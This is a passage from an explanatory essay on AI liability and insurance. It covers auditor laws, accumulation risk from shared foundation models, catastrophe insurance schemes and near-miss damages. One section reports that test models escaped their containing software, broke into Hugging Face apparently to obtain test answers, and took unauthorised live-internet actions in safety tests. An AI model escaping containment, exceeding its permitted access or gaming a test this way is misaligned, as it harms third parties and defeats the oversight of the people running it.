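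California has gone furthest. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that the governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, together with AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization (IVO) and the procedures for suspending one. Companies don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

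The law requires each IVO to report every year on its methods, funding sources and changes to its application, but not on its findings. An insurer would still have to get the findings from the customer.

Earlier versions of the bill gave companies a much stronger reason to take part. One version, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have made courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. Victims could still have won, so Wahl's description of this as an exemption from liability is too strong. But the presumption would have rewarded companies for finding a lenient certifier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside checks could protect AI companies more than people.

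Under the final law, the fact that a company had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. Amendments in August also removed a planned state commission and state safety standards. BSA, which represents software companies, welcomed those changes but still thinks it is too early for a single state to create its own system.

Other governments have done less. Virginia's new law only orders a study of the idea. Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme, according to Fathom. Two members of Congress from different parties have published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which would require large frontier developers to hire federally licensed IVOs to audit them (DLA Piper, 2026). For now, the lender has to judge an auditor's quality for itself.

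### When an untrue answer voids the policy

If an insurer relies on what the lender says about its controls, the lender can lose its cover if a statement is wrong. *Travelers v. International Control Services* (2022) is the standard example from cyber insurance. International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, had stated in its application that it used multi-factor authentication for administrators and remote access. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that the company had used it only to protect its firewall, and asked a federal court in Illinois to void the policy. The company agreed to this before the court ruled on the arguments, so the case sets no precedent, but it is an example of how an insurer may try to void a policy over a wrong statement about controls.

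The lender could get into the same trouble without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose it truthfully tells the insurer in January that staff review conversations every day. In March two reviewers leave and nobody replaces them. At the next renewal, someone in the finance department copies last year's answers. When the fault occurs, the insurer finds that nobody has reviewed conversations since March, returns the premium and refuses to pay $10 million. In many US states an insurer can do this even after an innocent mistake, if the answer was important to its decision. The lender's customers may then also go unpaid.

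Even a lender that cared only about money would expect to lose money by lying deliberately. If daily monitoring lowers the premium by $47,000, a lender that falsely claims to have it saves that amount each year. But if the insurer always discovers the lie after a fault, the lender also has a 1% chance of losing $10 million in cover, an expected cost of $100,000.

The people who run the controls should therefore check the answers before the lender sends them. Each answer should include a date and supporting evidence, such as "staff reviewed 60 conversations a day from January to June". The lender can also ask for a clause that lets the insurer void the policy only for deliberate falsehoods. If an auditor has confirmed the answers, the lender can more easily show that it was honest, as long as the auditor examined the control in question.

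### Findings that nobody wants in writing

Managers can use the validators' two pages about careless reviewers to fix the reviews, and the insurer can use the same pages to set a fairer price. But a customer's lawyer can use them to show that the lender knew about the problem and did nothing.

As in cyber insurance, the lender's lawyers might therefore prefer the validators to raise such problems only in conversation. The auditor and underwriter would then never learn of them, and the next head of customer service might not either. The legal danger comes mainly from findings that the lender recorded but ignored. If the lender records the repair, the deadline and the person responsible next to each finding, and meets the deadlines, the document becomes evidence that it took care.

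Companies could also share findings anonymously. Trout and colleagues propose a voluntary, anonymous database of AI incidents at NIST, the US standards agency, modelled on one that NASA runs for aviation. They would make disclosure compulsory for severe incidents. CSIS proposes a similar database and considers it the cheapest of its four recommendations. The lender could then warn others about reviewers who don't open contracts, without giving its own opponents a warning they could use against it. Anonymity may be hard to preserve if the press has already covered a large failure.

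### Three checks with the same blind spot

The lender may feel safe because three separate groups have examined its agent. Suppose the validators, the auditor and the underwriter each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%,

or 8 faults in 1,000. If they all use the same tests, they may miss the same faults, and the share could be as high as 20%, or 200 in 1,000.

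A partial overlap is almost as bad. Suppose half of each group's misses are faults that none of the three could find, such as errors visible only to someone who opens the contract. The three together would then miss about 10.1% of faults, compared with 11.1% for the validators and the auditor alone, so adding the third check catches only about one more fault in a hundred.

Checks that seem separate can overlap. The auditor may rerun the validators' tests, or the validators, auditor and underwriter may all use the same AI model to grade the answers. An underwriter who only reads the audit report adds no check. If an agent's certificate and insurance both depend on the same firm's tests, the furniture shops should count the two as one piece of evidence.

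The lender can measure how much the validators' and the auditor's misses overlap by planting 100 faults in a copy of the agent and comparing which ones each misses. If each misses 20 and their mistakes are independent, they should both miss about four of the same faults. If they both miss the same 15, they tend to overlook the same kinds of fault, and paying either of them to run more of the same tests won't help much.

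It would be better to give them different work. The validators could run scripted conversations, the auditor could compare real conversations with the customers' contracts, and the underwriter could examine near misses and the limits that software places on the agent. Each might still miss 20% of faults, but they would be less likely to miss the same ones.

### Does the discount pay for care?

Even if the information reaches the underwriter intact, the lender still has to decide whether care is worth its cost. If staff read ten conversations a day, they would in most cases find the systematic fault and switch the agent off within about a week. The loss would fall from $40 million to $7.7 million, of which the insurer would pay $7.2 million after the deductible. Its expected claim would then be $72,000 a year, and the premium would fall from $167,000 to $120,000. With 60 reviews a day, the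 loss would fall further, to about $2.2 million.

| Conversations read each day | Cost of reading | Premium | Expected loss above the limit | Total a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $167,000 | $295,000 | $462,000 |
| 10 | $12,000 | $120,000 | $0 | $132,000 |
| 60 | $73,000 | $28,000 | $0 | $101,000 |

(The table leaves out the deductible, which the lender pays in every case.)

The first ten reviews a day save the lender $47,000 in premium. They also remove a 1% chance of having to pay $29.5 million above the limit, an expected loss of $295,000 a year. About 86% of the gain therefore comes from avoiding this uninsured loss. A lender that could afford the full loss from the fault should do these reviews even if its insurer gives no discount.

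The next 50 reviews cost another $61,000 a year, and almost all of the saving goes to the insurer, because the loss is already below the limit. The lender gains financially from doing them only if the insurer passes on enough of that saving. The further discount of $92,000 in the table is enough, but it assumes that the insurer's expenses and profit shrink along with its claims. If they stayed at $67,000, the further discount would be only $55,000, and the extra reviews would cost the lender more than they saved it. Premium discounts are therefore most useful for encouraging care that reduces the insurer's part of the loss.

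The insurer may want an audit before it believes that the reviews take place. Assume the audit costs $150,000 a year. If the reviews already work, the lender gains the $295,000 with or without the audit, so the audit earns it only the $47,000 discount, which is $103,000 less than the audit costs.

The audit could still be worthwhile if it reveals that the reviews don't work. Suppose the auditor would notice this 70% of the time and the lender would then fix the reviews. Finding the problem is worth $295,000 a year, so the audit breaks even if the lender thinks there is about a 50% chance that its reviews are useless. A lender that doubtful should first have its own validators plant some faults to test the reviews, which costs far less. Otherwise, the audit makes sense only if somebody else also values it, such as the furniture shops, and their business would have to cover the $103,000 annual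 shortfall.

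## Losses too large or too widely shared to insure

The lender's $167,000 premium makes sense for its insurer only if a fault at the lender is unlikely to affect the insurer's other customers in the same year. Many of those customers probably run agents on the same foundation model, so one bad update could bring claims from all of them at once, which insurers call accumulation.

### Two hundred policies and one bad update

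Suppose the insurer sells the lender's policy, with its $10 million limit, to 200 similar firms and collects about $33 million in premiums. If each firm has an independent 1% chance of a systematic fault, the insurer can expect two claims a year, costing $20 million. In about one year in seven, it will face four or more claims, which cost more than it collects in premiums. But it should face more than six claims less than once in 200 years.

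Now suppose that all 200 firms use one foundation model, and only a bad update to this model can cause the fault. The insurer still expects to pay $20 million a year. But it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100, and in the remaining year it owes every firm $10 million, or $2 billion in total.

Regulators typically make insurers hold enough capital to survive a loss that comes once in 200 years, according to Trout and colleagues. If investors want 8% a year for putting up that capital, the two cases compare as follows:

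| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $20 million | $20 million |
| Claims in a once-in-200-years year | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Capital needed on top of premiums | $27 million | $1.97 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital, per policy | $11,000 | $787,000 |

The insurer would have to raise the premium from $167,000 to more than $900,000 for an expected payout of $100,000, and hardly any lender would buy coverage at that price.

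An insurer that overlooked the problem could keep charging $167,000 for decades and look very profitable. If it had $300 million available when the update failed, it could pay each firm $1.5 million of the $10 million it had promised. The lender can't see this danger in its own policy, so it should ask the insurer how much the insurer would owe across all its policies if the lender's foundation model failed, and how much it could pay.

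The insurer can reduce the danger by choosing customers that use different models. If the 200 firms were split evenly among three models, each with its own 1% chance a year of a bad update, a bad update would cost about $667 million instead of $2 billion, but one would happen roughly every 33 years instead of every 100.

The market doesn't let insurers spread their risk much further than that. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI account for over 80% of foundation-model deployments, according to Trout and colleagues, and three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing services on which AI agents run. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then reversed the change a week later because many users found it sycophantic. An insurer with thousands of customers using an updated model would be exposed to claims from all of them during a week like that.

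Trout and colleagues point out that each developer offers several kinds of model, which fail in different ways, and that most companies building on these models keep a backup from another developer. The backup helps in an outage, which the lender would notice within minutes, but not when the agent is misreading contracts and nobody knows to switch.

Customers who use different models can still suffer losses at the same time. One court ruling could make all of them liable for something they previously didn't have to pay for, and unexpected changes in the law helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks that work on many models, and malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another. None of these attacks had caused a major loss by July 2026, perhaps partly because developers often replace and repair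 their software.

### What the CrowdStrike outage cost

The nearest real example is the global computer outage of 19 July 2024, caused by a faulty update to ordinary software from the security company CrowdStrike. The outage grounded planes and closed businesses (Gorelick, 2024).

The modelling firm Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage directly cost US Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. It expected cyber insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of that, or $540 million to $1.08 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Fortune 500’s Insured Losses for CrowdStrike Could Reach $1 Billion* (2024). The companies would have to bear the remaining $4.3 billion or more, because many had large deductibles and policy limits that were low for a loss of this size. The average airline lost $143 million, so even a $25 million policy with no deductible would have covered only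 about a sixth of its loss.

Cybersecurity Dive cites a second estimate, from CyberCube, that the outage would cost the whole cyber insurance market $400 million to $1.5 billion, possibly its worst single loss in 20 years. Both firms made their estimates within a week of the outage, so these are forecasts, not counts of paid claims. CrowdStrike offered customers about $60 million in credits, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. That is about 1% of what the Fortune 500 lost.

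Insurers coped well. Trout cites early reports that premiums did not rise much afterwards and concludes that insurers had priced such an event correctly. Insurers also coped partly because they had limited what they could owe, which left their customers to bear the rest of the loss.

Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* recommends spreading cyber policies across industries, suppliers and company sizes. For AI, spreading across suppliers matters most, because covering a bank, a hospital and a furniture shop does little to spread an insurer's risk if all three use the same model.

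CSIS argues that accumulation risk is worse for AI than for cyber, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But CrowdStrike's update did spread that way, as the same paper notes. A more convincing difference is that AI failures can take longer to notice. CrowdStrike's blank screens were obvious on the first morning, while a faulty agent can keep producing plausible wrong answers for weeks.

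### When the loss exceeds anyone's means

The $5.4 billion in losses from the CrowdStrike outage is small beside the catastrophes that many experts fear from frontier AI, such as an engineered pandemic, the collapse of critical infrastructure, or AI systems that escape human control. Trout and colleagues consider catastrophes above roughly $50 billion nearly uninsurable in conventional private markets. They put the health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at over $10 trillion.

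Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, but there have been warnings. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of models whose safeguards it had switched off. According to CSIS, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the software containing them, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test. They touched no customer data. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 safety-test runs.

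Insurance, audits and internal controls weaken as the possible harm grows. Insurers have no past catastrophes to base premiums on, and no company could pay the damages. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover would pay 0.6% of a $50 billion loss. Auditors cannot yet rule out that a developer is deceiving them, because the assurance level designed to rule this out isn't feasible.

A developer's risk team has to justify any delay against the cost of falling behind competitors. Suppose three more months of testing would remove a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The testing would be worth $1 billion to society. A developer with $100 billion can lose no more than that, so the testing would be worth only $100 million to its shareholders. If the delay would cost $500 million in lost business, a risk team that recommends it would be serving the public interest at the shareholders' expense.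 Trout adds that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident, which makes the team's job harder.

### Making developers insure one another

One response is to require frontier developers to buy insurance against catastrophes. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for such a requirement, modeled on the one for nuclear power. Trout has worked out how one might be designed, and warns that a careless version would achieve almost nothing.

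A carelessly designed insurance mandate would require thousands of developers and deployers to each carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms. Insurers would compete for this business, exclude the worst catastrophes and learn the right price only as claims came in. The richest developers would meet the requirement through their own insurance subsidiaries.

Trout would apply the duty only to the few frontier developers, and only to named catastrophic risks, with coverage limits of perhaps $2 billion or more. The insurer could not exclude attacks on infrastructure, biological weapons or failures that spread through many agents. It would need a high financial strength rating, and a developer's own subsidiary would not qualify as the insurer.

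Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell this cover. Based on conversations with them, Trout expects that they won't offer cover much above $500 million. He wants governments to encourage developers to insure one another through a mutual, and to threaten them with a joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, the state makes ordinary insurers share the risk. Developers would find this less attractive than a mutual because they would pay higher premiums and would not get back any surplus.

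Suppose five developers form a mutual, each with $2 billion of cover at a premium of 6%. Each pays in $120 million a year, or $600 million in total, so a single full claim would use up more than three years of premiums. If they shared that claim equally, the other four developers would pay $1.6 billion of it, so they would have good reason to inspect the fifth, and their engineers would know what to look for. All five would also have a reason to fund safety research together, since they would all save on claims.

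The plan has two weaknesses that the nuclear industry's mutual, which Trout uses as a template, has to a lesser degree. Five companies are a very small pool, and if they train their models in similar ways, the same flaw may affect them all. They are also fierce competitors, so a developer may not want its rivals' engineers inspecting an unreleased model. The five might also agree to treat one another leniently, or to make membership expensive for a sixth.

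Weil and Arnold (2025) point out in *Liability and Insurance Comments* that compulsory cover is also no substitute for liability. If a legislature required $2 billion of cover but protected developers from lawsuits, insurers would have few claims to pay.

### The nuclear scheme

The United States has had a layered scheme for covering nuclear accidents since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act because utilities would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. The amounts below come from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

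| Damage to the public | Who pays |
|---|---|
| The first $500 million | Private insurers, under the policy for the site of the accident |
| The next $15 billion | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor |
| About $750 million more | The same owners, through a surcharge of up to 5% |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides whether to provide more |

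The reactor owners pay their share only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full $158 million would take over six years. After a severe release of radiation, the operator must give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to spend years proving that somebody was careless. In exchange, the industry's liability is capped at the scheme's total. Trout and colleagues describe the government as paying for the final layer, but the act does not specify a source for the money.

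Only the first layer has ever paid out. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost over $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the limit for a similar accident at one American site would be $47.8 billion, about half that amount.

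An AI version would put private insurance first, then a shared fund from the developers, then the government. The developers' layer is the hardest to copy. If five developers had to raise $15 billion, each would owe $3 billion, nineteen times as much as the owner of one reactor. A catastrophe serious enough to reach that layer might also frighten customers and investors away from every AI company just when the developers had to pay. A fund that developers paid into in advance would be safer, but it would tie up billions of dollars.

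CSIS adds that the reactors are in known locations and one agency supervises them all. A faulty model, however, could cause losses at thousands of businesses in many industries, none of which share a regulator. Somebody would have to establish that these losses had a common cause before anyone paid.

### A public backstop and catastrophe bonds

Terrorism insurance offers a simpler precedent. Before September 2001, American insurers commonly included terrorism in business policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and they responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices steeply. Chicago's O'Hare Airport, by Trout's account, paid over 275 times as much for each dollar of cover. Some construction projects stopped because builders could no longer get the insurance their banks required.

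Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The Act requires commercial insurers to offer terrorism cover, which customers may decline, and the Treasury pays part of insurers' losses after an attack (InsureReinsure, *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034*, 2026). The programme expires in December 2027. In June 2026 the House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 to extend it by seven years, and senators have proposed a matching bill, according to APPA (2026), an association of public power utilities.

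The programme has never had to pay a claim (Office of Congressman Mike Flood, *House Passes Congressman Flood’s Terrorism Risk Insurance Reauthorization Bill*, 2026). It seems to have brought insurers back into the market, as intended, but nobody has yet seen how well it would work after an attack.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI but to wait for better data on losses before setting the amounts. It prefers the nuclear arrangement, in which the industry pays before the government does. The law would have to define in advance which model failures count, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies them. Vague wording can lead to expensive disputes like the one that followed the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, when the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses.

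The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think that worries about insuring AI are exaggerated and that a private market will develop without a government backstop. CSIS replies that the backstop would then never pay out and would cost nothing. It could still do harm, though, because insurers and developers who expect the government to cover losses may take less care, even in years when it pays nothing.

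Catastrophe bonds would draw on investors' money instead of taxpayers'. Investors put money in a trust and receive high interest. If a defined catastrophe occurs, they lose some or all of their money, which the insurer uses to pay claims. Because the trust already holds the money, it is certain to be available, whereas a developer that promises to pay after an accident might not be able to.

Cover from catastrophe bonds is also expensive. If investors wanted 9% a year above the normal interest rate on a $500 million bond, the cover would cost $45 million a year. Some economists hope such prices would show how dangerous investors think AI is. But a 9% price could mean that investors see a 9% chance of losing everything, or that they see a 1% chance and want a large reward for a risk they don't understand. Trout and colleagues expect this lack of understanding to be a serious problem, since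 developers know so much more than investors. Catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

### Damages for near misses

All these schemes collect money for a catastrophe that has already happened. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay before one happens. He wants courts to hold them liable for harm from frontier AI even if they took reasonable care, as courts do with people who use dynamite or keep tigers. When a small harm shows that the developer was also risking an uninsurable catastrophe, he would have courts add punitive damages for that risk.

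Hugging Face might be able to bring such a case. Its loss was modest compared with the damage the same abilities could do to a power grid. If a court decided that the test had carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, it could add $1 billion to the compensation. The developer would then have to take the risk of a catastrophe seriously while it could still pay.

The method works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion in one case. If there are 100 near misses for every $1 trillion catastrophe, damages of $10 billion each add up to the full harm, but with only ten near misses they add up to a tenth of it. Weil accepts this limit. It matters most for an AI system that hides its intentions until it can do great damage, because such a system might give no warning.

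Courts would also have to estimate the risk. If one expert put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, the damages would be $1 billion or $10 million, and a jury would probably struggle to choose between the two estimates. Developers would have a strong reason not to disclose near misses, so the plan needs a duty to report them. The plan also conflicts with the insurance proposals, because Weil wants more punitive damages, while Trout and colleagues point out that limiting them makes liability easier to insure.

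### Can anyone put a price on it?

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell a safe frontier developer from a dangerous one, given how poorly they did this in cyber insurance. Trout offers nuclear power as a counterexample. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected serious reactor damage about once in 400 years of operation, while the government's best-known report estimated once in 20,000 years. In 1992, researchers compared both figures with the accident record and found that the insurers' estimate was closer.

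This is encouraging, but insurers' engineers could inspect the same reactor year after year, while a frontier model may be out of date before anyone has finished studying it. Trout also finds that insurers do badly with dangers they haven't thought of, such as the 2001 attacks or the long business closures during COVID-19. He therefore proposes that insurers search systematically for new threats. Even then, he expects prices to reflect mainly how much a developer's models are used.

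### Who gets the subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act call its liability limit an unjustified subsidy, and an AI scheme with a similar limit would invite the same complaint. Take again the $1 trillion catastrophe with a 0.1% chance each year. If developers were liable for at most $20 billion, they would bear $20 million of the expected yearly harm and everybody else would bear $980 million. Weil thinks such a limit makes sense only if the goal is to compensate victims and not to prevent the accident.

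Supporters of a backstop reply that the government would have to help after a catastrophe anyway, so developers already have this protection for free. An official scheme could at least charge them and set safety conditions. The argument is sound if the government does charge and inspect. According to Trout and colleagues, the nuclear scheme has earned the US government a modest profit. They regard the terrorism programme as a plain subsidy, and cite evidence that it has made policyholders less careful.

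Governments support vaccines and nuclear power partly because the public benefits from them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* questions whether the same reason justifies using public money to support private AI companies. A national fund might also leave out victims abroad, although a catastrophe could easily cross borders and cost more than any one country could pay.

### Insurers and politics

An insurer that covers every frontier developer might lobby for weaker liability laws, since it would save money whenever victims lost in court. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby in the other direction, and cites a study that found that insurers had surprisingly little influence on American liability reforms of the 1970s and 1980s. Insurers have also campaigned for stricter rules, such as compulsory airbags.

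These examples mostly concern ordinary insurers. A mutual would belong to the developers, who would have more to gain from weak regulation than a car insurer does. Trout is more concerned that governments will rely on a private inspector and never build their own expertise. He suggests that governments and private inspectors can share information and that the threat of state intervention keeps the inspectors honest, but he leaves a full answer to later work.

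### Harm that money cannot repair

Compensation does little for people who have died, and after human extinction there would be nobody to receive it. Even a smaller disaster could leave courts and banks unable to function. Trout would answer that an insurer with $2 billion at stake has a reason to prevent the catastrophe, even if its money could not repair the damage.

That reason is fairly weak. If the $1 trillion catastrophe has a 0.1% chance each year, the insurer's expected annual loss is $2 million, while society's is $1 billion. On that basis alone, the insurer wouldn't pay $3 million a year for tests that removed the entire risk. Trout suspects that, beyond a certain level of damage, larger potential losses wouldn't make insurers and developers try much harder anyway, but he has no measurements to support this. A regulator could require the tests because they would save society an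 expected $1 billion a year.

### Stopping the harm in advance

People who find these objections decisive want direct government control instead. A government could license frontier developers, require them to report dangerous incidents, require approval before each model is released, as regulators do with new drugs, or ban models above a certain level of ability. These measures don't depend on victims being able to sue or companies being able to pay damages.

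Weil and Arnold object that such rules impose their costs immediately and require officials to know which precautions work, when even the developers don't know. Liability lets the company choose the precautions, and the court decides afterwards with more of the facts. Weil goes further and says that no set of rules short of a worldwide ban on models beyond some level of ability could make frontier AI safe. He means this as an argument for liability, but someone who expects the worst could accept his premise and ask for the ban instead.

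The two sides disagree mostly about what should happen while nobody knows whether a model is safe. An approval system keeps it unreleased, so the public may wait years for a useful and harmless product. Under liability the developer may release it, but people will be harmed if that was a mistake. Liability is the better choice for the lender's misread contracts, because the damage is limited and the lender can repay it. The case for approval is much stronger when the harm is a catastrophe that nobody can undo. Weil himself would consider an approval system if near misses turned out to be rare.

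A licence would have to cover how developers train and test their models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a rule that applied only to releases would not have prevented the break-in. Countries would also have to agree on similar terms, or a developer could move to one with weaker rules.

Reporting duties are the easiest part to defend, because regulators, courts and insurers all need to know about near misses. Illinois already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A government can also require both a licence and insurance, as the United States does for owners of nuclear reactors.
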